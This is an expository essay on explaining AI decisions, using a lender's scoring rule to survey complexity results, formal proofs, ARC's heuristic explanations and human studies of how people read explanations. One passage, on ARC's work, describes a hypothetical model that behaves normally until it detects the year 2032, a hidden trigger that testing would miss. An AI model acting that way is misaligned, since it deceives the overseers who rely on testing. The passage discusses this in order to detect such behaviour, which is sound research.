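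Barceló and colleagues prove that, for a rule that adds up points, a simple method always finds a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision. The method ranks the facts by how strongly they count towards the decision, then tests the top fact, the top two, and so on until a set passes. The applicant's missing income counts 4 towards refusal and her missing savings count 1, while her other two facts count against refusal and rank last. Her missing income fails the test alone but passes when combined with her missing savings. A rule with 50 facts would need at most 50 tests, although it has more than a quadrillion possible sets of facts.

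Some decisions have several sufficient reasons. If an applicant satisfies all four conditions, a steady income and a clean record are enough to guarantee her approval, and so are a steady income and a long-held job. A law that required the lender to give "the" sufficient reason would let it pick whichever one it preferred.

### Why neural networks are harder

Ranking works because each fact moves the score by a fixed amount in one direction. In a network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues study networks built from ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a and b are each 0 or 1, two small units are enough to do logic:

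NOT a = relu(1 − a)

a AND b = relu(a + b − 1)

The second unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Networks built by stacking such units can behave like any logical circuit. A method that quickly found sufficient reasons for every network would therefore solve a large class of logic puzzles, and computer scientists strongly believe no such method exists.

Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of system. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

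| Question | Decision tree | Points rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other facts lead to approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Proving that a set of facts about an input determines a network's decision requires ruling out every input that shares those facts but gets a different decision. A single such input disproves the claim. With 30 other yes-or-no facts left open, there are about a billion ways to fill them in, and with 500, the number of ways has 151 digits. Finding the smallest set that determines the decision is harder still, because it requires searching over sets as well as inputs.

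The table also shows that whether a system is interpretable depends on what someone wants to ask about it. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's decision is hard in general, even though people usually regard trees as easy to interpret. Finding one for a points rule's decision is easy, but counting the rule's approvals is hard unless the points are small whole numbers, like the lender's.

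These results cover the worst case for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. A particular trained network may be much easier to explain, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures everything people mean by interpretability. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because "every x′" includes applications in which most of the words are gibberish. A set of words that determined the decision even when the rest were gibberish might have to include nearly the whole letter, so someone has to specify which alternative applications count. The lender must also remove the random draw, for example by always taking the most probable token, because otherwise M(x) has no single value.

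Theorists have since studied other systems. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) covers the family of models that includes the lender's rule. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when a model that combines several smaller ones can be explained efficiently, and describes its contribution as predominantly theoretical. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a query language for explaining classification models, so that a user can write a question formally instead of waiting for someone to program a method for it. This work is still far from explaining how a chatbot reads a letter.

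### Settling for most cases

An explanation can be shorter if it only has to hold for nearly every input, instead of every input. A set of facts then explains a decision if at least a chosen share of the inputs that match those facts get the same decision.

Suppose the lender sets that share at 85%. Of the eight kinds of applicant without a steady income, seven (87.5%) are refused, so the lender could drop savings from the explanation and write, "We refused you because you have no steady income." The one exception is an applicant with a clean record, a long-held job and savings. Our applicant would fit that description if she had savings. The approximate explanation is accurate for most people without a steady income, but it leaves out the one fact that would have changed her result.

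The 87.5% is also based on the assumption that every combination of the other facts is equally common. If people with long-held jobs and clean records usually have savings, the exception will occur more often than one time in eight. An approximate explanation therefore needs to describe the population used to calculate its percentage.

For a language model, the lender could estimate such a share by random sampling. A thousand altered applications would normally give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true share, provided the lender can generate realistic ones. But sampling can't distinguish "never" from "once in a trillion". Barceló and colleagues show that this difficulty is general. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can estimate the count to within a small percentage of its true value for every network, however small that count is. One case in a trillion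 will rarely matter to a refused borrower, but it might matter a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether a widely used system will ever do something catastrophic.

### Proofs about a model's performance

An auditor can ask for a proof about the system as a whole, such as a proof of how many of the 16 kinds of applicant the lender approves. She could score all 16 and find that the lender approves exactly 7. If she understands the rule, she can prove a minimum with fewer checks. A steady income and a clean record are worth 7 points whatever else is true, so one check proves that the lender approves at least 4 kinds. A second check, on a steady income and a long-held job, raises the minimum to 6. A third, on an applicant with everything except a steady income, raises it to 7.

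Gross and colleagues studied this trade-off in a 2024 paper on compact proofs of model performance. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a model on every possible list proves its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. The researchers used their understanding of the model's mechanism to shorten the proofs. The guaranteed accuracy then fell below the true accuracy wherever their account of the mechanism was only approximate. Understanding more of the mechanism allowed a shorter proof for the same guarantee, or a better guarantee from a proof of the same length.

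A formal proof gives explanations a test that is difficult to pass by sounding good. A proof that relies on a false claim about the mechanism fails when a program checks it, whereas the reconstruction score barely changed when Denamganaï replaced one claim in a verbaliser's description with a false one. But a proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. If part of the network contributes small errors with no pattern, the proof must assume the worst case for each one, and these allowances add up from layer to layer. In a large enough network, they can leave a guarantee that is true but too weak to be useful.

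A proof about a system's accuracy doesn't explain an individual refusal. To explain one, an auditor would need a formal account of the steps that led to it, such as one based on causal abstraction, which tests whether a simpler algorithm matches what happens inside the network.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping advanced AI under human control, has described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It uses heuristic explanations instead of proofs, giving up certainty in the hope of explaining much larger networks. A heuristic explanation supports a good estimate of what a network does but does not guarantee that the estimate is correct.

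The lender's rule shows how such an estimate works. If each of the four facts is true for half of all applicants and the facts vary independently, the average score is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, and the variance, which measures how widely scores spread, is (16 + 9 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 7.5. A bell curve with that average and variance, cut halfway between 5 and 6, gives an estimated approval rate of 42.8%. The true rate is 7 out of 16, or 43.75%. The estimate required no list of cases and no test applications, but it assumes that the facts vary independently, which might not hold. If steady incomes and long-held jobs always occurred together, the true rate would be 50%, and the explanation would have to include that connection.

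Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry this kind of calculation through a network layer by layer. They start with the average and spread of the inputs. At each layer, they calculate how the weights change those quantities, then approximate the effect of the units. For more accuracy, they also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat random sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grows with the width of the network, but it works less well on deeper networks.

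This experiment used random weights and random noise as inputs. An untrained network has learned nothing that needs explaining, so the experiment does not yet address the hardest part, which is explaining what a trained network has learned.

ARC's standard for trained networks appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its progress in 2025. An estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows the time of 10,000 runs. Within that time it must achieve

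(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

which is the accuracy one would expect from spending the same time on random samples. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. As it stands, this standard has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring accurate estimates, on average, for questions picked at random after the explanation is complete.

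The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, it must not extrapolate from the cases it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a network takes inputs of n binary digits, its explanation suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. ARC's estimator would give 100 ÷ 2ⁿ, counting 1 for each tested input and 0 for the rest, until someone supplied a structural reason to expect 1 on other inputs.

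Such stubbornness makes sense if a model might behave differently when nobody is testing it. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of sampling in 2026 would expose it. Knowledge of structure could also make rare failures measurable. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results.

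A person could follow that example, but ARC expects most of what is inside a trained network to be far too complicated for anyone to follow. It accepts that a complete explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, because only the estimator needs to use it. A good argument for this is that a model with 1.6 trillion weights may have no complete explanation that a person could finish reading, and any limit on length would mean leaving things out. If a machine can use the full explanation to answer people's questions, people lose nothing by being unable to read it themselves.

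People using such an explanation have to know what to ask. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. ARC answered that it would let someone predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program stopped trying to win in certain situations, the estimate for those situations would fall. The explanation would not contain the word "trying" or teach anyone the rules of chess. Similarly, a refused applicant could learn her chance of approval with savings if she thought to ask about savings, but she would not get a stated reason for the refusal.

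Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation in principle, but less than 50% likely that finding one is feasible. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny models, one of which has 432 parameters, and ARC would regard success on it as a huge milestone. A commenter claimed to have computed the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private.

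Much of the scepticism concerns where the explanations would come from. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator. He also points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing except its outputs. If the same can happen to a network, nobody could reliably explain such a network from its weights. ARC proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which might take as much computation as the training itself. A lender who licenses a finished model could not do this, so a legal duty to supply such an explanation would have to fall on the developer.

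David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that everything in a model has a structural explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and this fact can't be derived from any deeper mechanism. A method that searches for explanations could waste time on millions of bare facts like this, or skip something dangerous because it looks like another bare fact. ARC has so far avoided the problem by working on small networks with formally defined tasks.

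Another commenter called the agenda a bet on P = NP, meaning that it assumes fast methods exist for problems like those in the table above. ARC replied that the work might well fail but has little to do with that question, which seems right. The hardness results rule out a method that quickly gives exact answers for every possible network from its weights alone. ARC's estimator also receives an explanation, and it only has to do as well as sampling.

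ARC's programme includes a proposed method for telling whether a model produced a good-looking output for the right reasons, which is the part of the programme closest to what a refused applicant wants. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

### Testing whether people can read logic

Unlike ARC, many researchers who work with formal specifications present them as something people can read. A specification is a set of exact rules for what a system may do, and each symbol in it has a stated meaning, unlike a network's weights. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that this helps. They found 25 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that claimed that people can interpret specifications written in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. In none of them had anyone but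 the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, using signal temporal logic. In this notation, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Replacing G with F means that z is below 1.69 at least once in that period. The participants learned the logic's symbols and the rules of a capture-the-flag game played on a grid, and practised with feedback. For each test case, they saw the starting positions and a specification that limited the blue team's movements.

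Participants judged whether every plan the specification allowed would win the game for blue. They could answer that every plan would win, that no plan could satisfy the specification, or that some permitted plan would let blue lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in every answer. They earned extra money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could have expected 50%.

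Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as English text with indented lines, and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English version, and several commented that it helped to see what the symbols meant. But the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so the difficulty was evidently more than unfamiliar notation.

Participants called specifications valid more often than invalid, both when they were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor with that habit would approve systems that should be rejected.

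People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely among the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

Some features of the experiment made it a hard test. The game was new to everyone, and specialists in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Participants earned money for correct answers but faced none of the consequences of a real system failing. With only 62 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from plain English. Other features made the test easier. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, enough to strain working memory but far fewer than most real robots would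 need, and the opposing team never moved. Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as a prediction of how well people would do at work.

Earlier studies found better results, but they tested people with some training on easier tasks. Siu and colleagues report that students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about the symbols of the language Z, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. In work by Greenman and colleagues, students and researchers did better than the capture-the-flag players, but they only had to judge whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. The players had to consider every case the specification allowed, and most formal explanations make claims about every allowed case.

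A sufficient reason is one of them, since it covers everyone who shares certain facts. Our applicant can still check hers by hand, because it fixes two of the four facts and the other two allow only four combinations. If the rule used 30 facts, she would have to rely on a program to check it.

### Attaching a plain summary

If a machine does the checking, people only have to understand what it checked. Engineers at the German company Bosch have tried out a tool based on this division of labour, which Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) describe in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. It works with a model checker, a program that takes a model K of a system and a requirement φ and determines whether K satisfies φ:

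K ⊨ φ

When the requirement fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to a violation. For the claim that nobody without a steady income gets a loan, the counterexample would be the applicant who has everything except a steady income. For a car component, it can be a long printout of variables and values. The Bosch tool finds the components and requirements at fault, describes the conflict in structured English, and highlights the relevant states in the printout.

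Most of the 41 engineers who answered a survey thought formal verification could make systems safer, but many found the notation and results hard to understand. Another 13, all familiar with formal methods, tried the tool, and most said it gave them a better and quicker understanding than the model checker's raw output did.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study had no control group, relied on the engineers' opinions for the comparison, and was run by the researchers who developed the tool. Siu's participants also preferred English text, but it didn't make them more accurate. Still, besides translating symbols, the Bosch tool picks out the part of a long result that matters, which the English version of the capture-the-flag specifications did not do. It also starts from a failure that the machine has already found, so an engineer using it isn't tempted to call a faulty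 specification valid.

Mistakes can enter when a person translates a requirement into formal logic, before any proof begins. At Bosch, a person does this translation by hand, and the model checker can only check what that person wrote. Siu and colleagues note that Greenman's participants did well at turning logic into English but had many misconceptions when turning English into logic. For example, a lender might want to prove that its decisions don't depend on where people live, and write this as "changing the postcode field never changes the result". A program could prove that statement while the model still refused people because of street names in their letters. The correct proof would then falsely reassure applicants.

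A commenter on *Returning to ARC* distinguished verification, checking whether a thing is right, from validation, checking whether it is the right thing. A program can do the verification once someone has written down a precise question. People have to decide whether that question captures what they care about before anyone can trust the answer.

Whoever writes the summary can introduce further mistakes. To keep a letter short, they could reduce the sufficient reason "no steady income and no savings" to "because you have no steady income". A proof that the lender approves at least 4 of 16 kinds of applicant could become a statement that it approves a quarter of applicants. The writer could also report an estimate of 42.8% without mentioning that it assumes independence. If a language model writes the summary, it can also invent details, and readers may believe them more readily because they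 know there is a proof.

For a rule as simple as the lender's, a fixed sentence would avoid most of this: "An applicant with no steady income and no savings cannot reach 6 points, whatever their other answers." Software can fill in the facts from the sufficient reason, and another program can read them back and confirm that they match. The sentence is stiff, but the applicant can rely on it. If the lender adds anything else, such as a suggestion to open a savings account, the letter should make clear that the program didn't check it.

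## How large an explanation people can use

An applicant has to think about two facts at once to use the sentence about income and savings, and she would have to think about far more to use a longer explanation. A requirement could limit the size of an explanation so that people can use it, but someone would have to set the limit. Psychologists have studied the limits of memory and reasoning since the 1950s, and computer scientists have tested explanations of different sizes on several thousand volunteers, but neither group has found one number that a legislature could simply adopt.

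### Seven items, or four

The best-known figure is seven, from *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it. They could repeat about seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits of information at 3.3 bits per digit, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A word picked from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people should have managed only two or three words. They managed about five. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, meaning familiar units, however much information each one contains. He was less sure about the number itself, and suspected it was a coincidence that seven had also turned up in experiments on judging tones and counting dots.

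Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), estimated that people can hold about four chunks in short-term memory when they cannot rehearse or group the items. The limit also varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can hold around eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about the limit, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) reports five experiments that compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

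People may also remember the items but forget how they go together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists of different lengths. They made more mistakes on longer lists, mostly by confusing one word on the list with another, and very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. An applicant who had read the lender's rule and put it away might remember the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 but think that savings were worth 2.

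People can reason about only a few interacting variables at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three interacting variables and four. With five, people did no better than guessing. According to a University of Queensland (2005) news release about the research, an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that ignores some variables, and so make the wrong decision.

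By this measure the lender's rule is at the limit, because whether savings matter depends on the other three facts. But most people could apply it without trouble, because the points let them add one number at a time and remember only the running total. Halford's team chose problems that people couldn't easily split up like this. So the number of facts a reader has to consider together depends on both the rule and how the explanation is written.

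This is one reason the psychology doesn't translate into a page limit. Another is that the memory experiments took the list away, whereas an applicant can keep her letter, reread it and make notes. A longer explanation can even be easier to use. The lender could print a table of all 16 kinds of applicant with the decision next to each, and the applicant would only have to find her own row. Research from 2011 on credit scoring found that people preferred tables like this and were more accurate with them than with the other formats tested.

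Someone who has to work from memory, such as a loan officer talking to a customer, is in a situation closer to that of the psychology experiments. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's output with its explanation in view and then without it. Those who had learned if-then rules predicted significantly better while they could see the rules. Weights, like the lender's points, seemed easier to internalise. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect.

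### Longer explanations take longer to use

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367, having excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. Each participant read sets of rules about what to feed imaginary aliens, or how to treat their illnesses. Because the aliens were imaginary, nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

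In three tasks, participants predicted the system's recommendation from the rules and some facts about an alien (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules (verification), and judged whether changing one fact would change that result (counterfactual). The researchers varied the number of lines from 2 to 10, the length of each line, the number of new concepts from 1 to 5, and how often a condition was repeated. They counted response times only for correct answers.

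| Addition to the explanation | Estimated extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

Each range gives the results for the food and medical versions. New concepts added by far the most time. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when the rules spelled it out each time. Suppose the lender defined an "established applicant" as someone with a long-held job and no past default, and used that phrase in its letter. The letter might be shorter, but on this evidence it could take longer to understand.

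None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty therefore showed up in response times instead. Unlike a participant paid to finish, an applicant may give up on a confusing letter. The kind of question did affect accuracy. Our applicant's question, "Would savings have changed the result?", is counterfactual, and participants got more counterfactual questions wrong than simulation questions and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them.

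People are more likely to make mistakes when an explanation requires a long calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had 1,000 people work through three kinds of model by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs, much like the lender's rule), and a tiny neural network. Each person worked out the model's answer for one input, then for a slightly altered one. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

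| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the altered input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on either question, so people learned almost nothing about how the neural network would respond to a small change, even though they could see its weights and their own earlier working.

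Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each calculation needed, such as looking up a value, multiplying or comparing. A path through five levels of a decision tree took 17 operations, and a path through ten levels took 32. With more operations, people took longer and, for trees, made more mistakes. They consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. This suggests a possible limit on how many operations people can follow, but only the neural networks needed that many, so the difficulty may have come from the kind of model.

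The lender's rule takes about eight operations: four lookups, three additions and a comparison. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs billions of multiplications for every token. Any explanation that a person can work through has to describe far less than the model's full calculation.

### Missing a mistake in plain view

People can predict a model's output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a pricing model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had a model that used all eight, and others had one that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half of the people with a model could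 see its weights.

As expected, people were best at predicting the model's output when it used two facts and they could see the weights. But on ordinary apartments, these people followed the model's advice no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. They could have done better by following it more closely, since the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the weights corrected the model less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

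The likely cause is information overload. In a later experiment, the researchers showed some people a note saying the apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they gave their own estimate before seeing it. On ordinary apartments too, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the result was the same in both of the first two experiments.

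A loan officer reviewing refusals could make the same kind of mistake. If an application lists a job start date before the applicant was born, a table of weights might distract the officer from it. A warning about the date would be more useful and would add only one line to the explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models write explanations that are much easier to read than tables of weights, and people tend to find them convincing. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By the formula Mayne and colleagues used, the accuracy gain is about 5%, well below what they found when language models made the predictions.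 The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and explained different models.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, and fewer of the people who received them were more accurate than the AI.

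People's ratings of how much they trust an explanation are a poor guide to its quality. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated unfaithful ones as highly as genuine ones. It also covers an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Showing people sources, or inconsistencies in the model's response, made them rely less on wrong answers.

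On some tasks, however, explanations from language models can help a lot. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with a model's answers. People who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5%. The model alone got 60%. People who saw explanations from human experts got 55.5%. Even with the model's explanations, people corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

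The difference may come from what people can check. Someone answering a logic question can check each step of an explanation against the question, and a good argument helps her whether or not the model used it. An applicant who has been refused can check the stated reasons only for factual errors about herself.

These experiments compared different kinds of explanation, or explanations with none, so they don't isolate the effect of length. Some research on long chains of thought comes closer. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a model's reasoning said long chains overloaded them, and several lost track when the model went back and corrected itself. Different people concentrated on different parts, such as the initial plan or the key assumptions, so a long text that several people have checked may still contain passages that nobody read carefully.

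*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people how easily they could follow several versions of a model's reasoning. The raw chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 got a median rating of 3.46, and reasoning generated by an algorithm known to be correct got 4.84. Summaries of the raw chains scored between the two, as did explanations written afterwards. But these ratings measure ease of reading, and leaving out the step that decided the answer can make a summary easier to follow.

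Longer explanations sometimes leave people better informed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which 17 non-experts understood a recommendation system better when they knew the whole process behind its suggestions. Lage and colleagues cite research on medical software in which Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations made people trust the system more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A size limit chosen to maximise trust could therefore be too high for people who need to catch mistakes.

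### Fitting more into four chunks

Training can greatly increase how much a person fits into one chunk. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith in which 20 people could repeat about nine binary digits. Smith taught them to group the digits and rename each group, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. After five or ten minutes of study they all improved, but by less than he had expected. He then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

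This helps to explain why new concepts slowed people down in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. A named concept becomes a chunk only after the reader has learned what the name means. "Debt-to-income ratio" is a single familiar idea for a loan officer, but an applicant may have to stop and work it out. The same letter can therefore contain more chunks for the applicant than for the loan officer.

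Chunks can also contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of paragraphs made of phrases, which are made of words, which are made of letters. An explanation can have the same structure, with a short summary on top and more detail below each part of it. Suppose every description has four parts, and each part has its own four-part description. After n layers this covers

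4 × 4 × … × 4 = 4ⁿ

items at the bottom. Fourteen layers are enough for 268 million items, more than the 200 million activations that DeepSeek-V4 produces for a 500-token loan application. Someone following one path from top to bottom would read only 14 × 4 = 56 items.

The arithmetic makes this look easier than it is, because every description has to be a fair summary of everything below it. If each description independently had a 5% chance of hiding what mattered in the case, a path of 14 would be sound only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). The parts also have to be fairly separate. If one part's effect depends on a detail in a distant branch, someone reading down a single path will miss it. The lender's facts would fit neatly into such a scheme, but nobody knows how much of a large language model would.

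Tools can take over work that people do badly. A calculator would have done much of the arithmetic in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, and the Bosch tool picked out the relevant lines of a long printout. People checking chains of thought in *When the Chain Breaks* looked things up online, and one wanted software to review each step and flag possible errors. With such software, a person would need to understand only the flagged steps, but she would have to rely on it to catch every error.

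### Does anyone understand a laptop?

A company can also divide an explanation among its staff, so no one has to understand all of it. Daniel Filan, who was researching how to make neural networks more modular, discussed this with a critic online in 2020. Filan wanted developers to understand the mechanisms inside a powerful AI system before deploying it, so they could tell whether it was dangerous. The critic answered that they did not understand how a laptop works at that level, even with a lot of training in computer science. People designed laptops to be understandable and have put great effort into teaching others how they work, and neural networks have neither advantage.

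Filan replied that only the developers needed this understanding, and that he thought laptop makers had it. The critic said they would be "shocked" if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website down to its gates, the tiny circuits that do its logic. The critic would be surprised if anyone understood even how it starts up in that much detail.

Filan thought it was enough for people to understand the laptop's intermediate parts and how they combine to make it work. Someone has to understand the lowest level, but it need not be the same person who understands the levels above. The critic then withdrew the example, explaining that it was meant to show that this kind of understanding is hard, not that one person must have all of it.

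Filan seems right about laptops, and a strict limit on what one person can understand would rule out explanations of almost every complicated machine. Another participant defended Filan's approach by pointing out that laptops "did not fall out of the sky one day". Engineers designed the parts separately, tested them and agreed how they should connect. The critic replied that a neural network trained all at once is more like a laptop that did fall out of the sky. Its developers get a finished system and then have to find its parts, if it has any clear ones. Building the network from parts that people already understood would avoid this problem, but the critic thought it would make developers much less competitive. As a compromise, Filan suggested that developers train a moderately capable system, work out what its parts do, and use those parts in training a more capable one.

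The critic also objected that any team's descriptions of parts will always leave something out, and a dangerous problem might be in what they omit. Programmers who understand every line they write still produce bugs. Filan answered that developers could retrain a part until it matched their description more closely. He hoped that the remaining errors would be unrelated to one another and would make the system perform worse without causing a disaster.

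Cost is another difficulty. The critic estimated that researchers had spent ten person-years understanding a single image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that came to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train that kind of model. The critic listed several reasons why the true ratio would be lower, including the cost of collecting data, and Filan expected later work to benefit from what the first researchers had learned. Large models also cost far more to train now. Still, hiring alone can't solve the problem. If 1,000 people split the reading of DeepSeek-V4's weights at one per second, each would need about 50 years, and none would know what the others had read.

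A refused applicant usually has no team, so a size limit on her letter has to suit one person reading alone. A limit for developers or auditors could instead apply to each part of an explanation. Each part might have to be small enough for one specialist to understand, and the top-level description of how the parts fit together small enough for one person to understand. Someone would also have to be responsible for checking the connections, because specialists who each understand their own part can all miss a problem that arises between two parts.

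### What a size limit could count

A word limit is the easiest limit to check, but it can favor explanations that are harder to use. A lender could meet a strict one by replacing ordinary phrases with defined terms, even though defined terms slowed people down more than extra lines did. The lender's rule fits into about 17 words, while a list of all 16 kinds of applicant would take at least 80, but some applicants would find the list easier because it needs no arithmetic.

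A limit on the number of rules or reasons, like the four-reason norm in US credit law, is almost as easy to enforce. It works best when each reason is simple, because a writer can otherwise join several conditions with "and", "or" and "unless" and report them as a single reason. Counting symbols would catch this in a formula, though Siu and colleagues' participants struggled even with fairly short formulas.

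Limiting new concepts would address the kind of complexity that hindered people most in the study by Lage and colleagues. Whoever enforced the limit would need to specify the reader, because a term that is new to an applicant may be familiar to an auditor. For letters to the public, a regulator could publish a list of terms it expects people to know and count everything else as new.

A requirement could also limit how many facts the reader must consider together. Results from Halford and colleagues suggest a limit of three or four, and three is safer. To follow "no steady income and no savings", the reader has to consider only two. For a longer rule, the count should depend on whether she can deal with the facts one at a time, as she can when adding up points. This measure is the closest to what psychologists have tested, but no one has yet shown that a program can calculate it reliably for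 ordinary prose.

Reading time reflects all of these difficulties at once, but someone has to measure it on real readers. A lender could give sample letters to people like its applicants, ask what would have changed the decision, and record how long they took and how many were right. Time alone would be misleading, since people can read a persuasive letter quickly and misunderstand it. The lender should also put a wrong fact or a faulty reason into some of the letters and count how many readers notice, because people in the apartment experiments could predict the model well and still accept its worst mistake. A test for auditors could allow days instead of minutes and let a team work on it together.

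## How much an explanation may leave out

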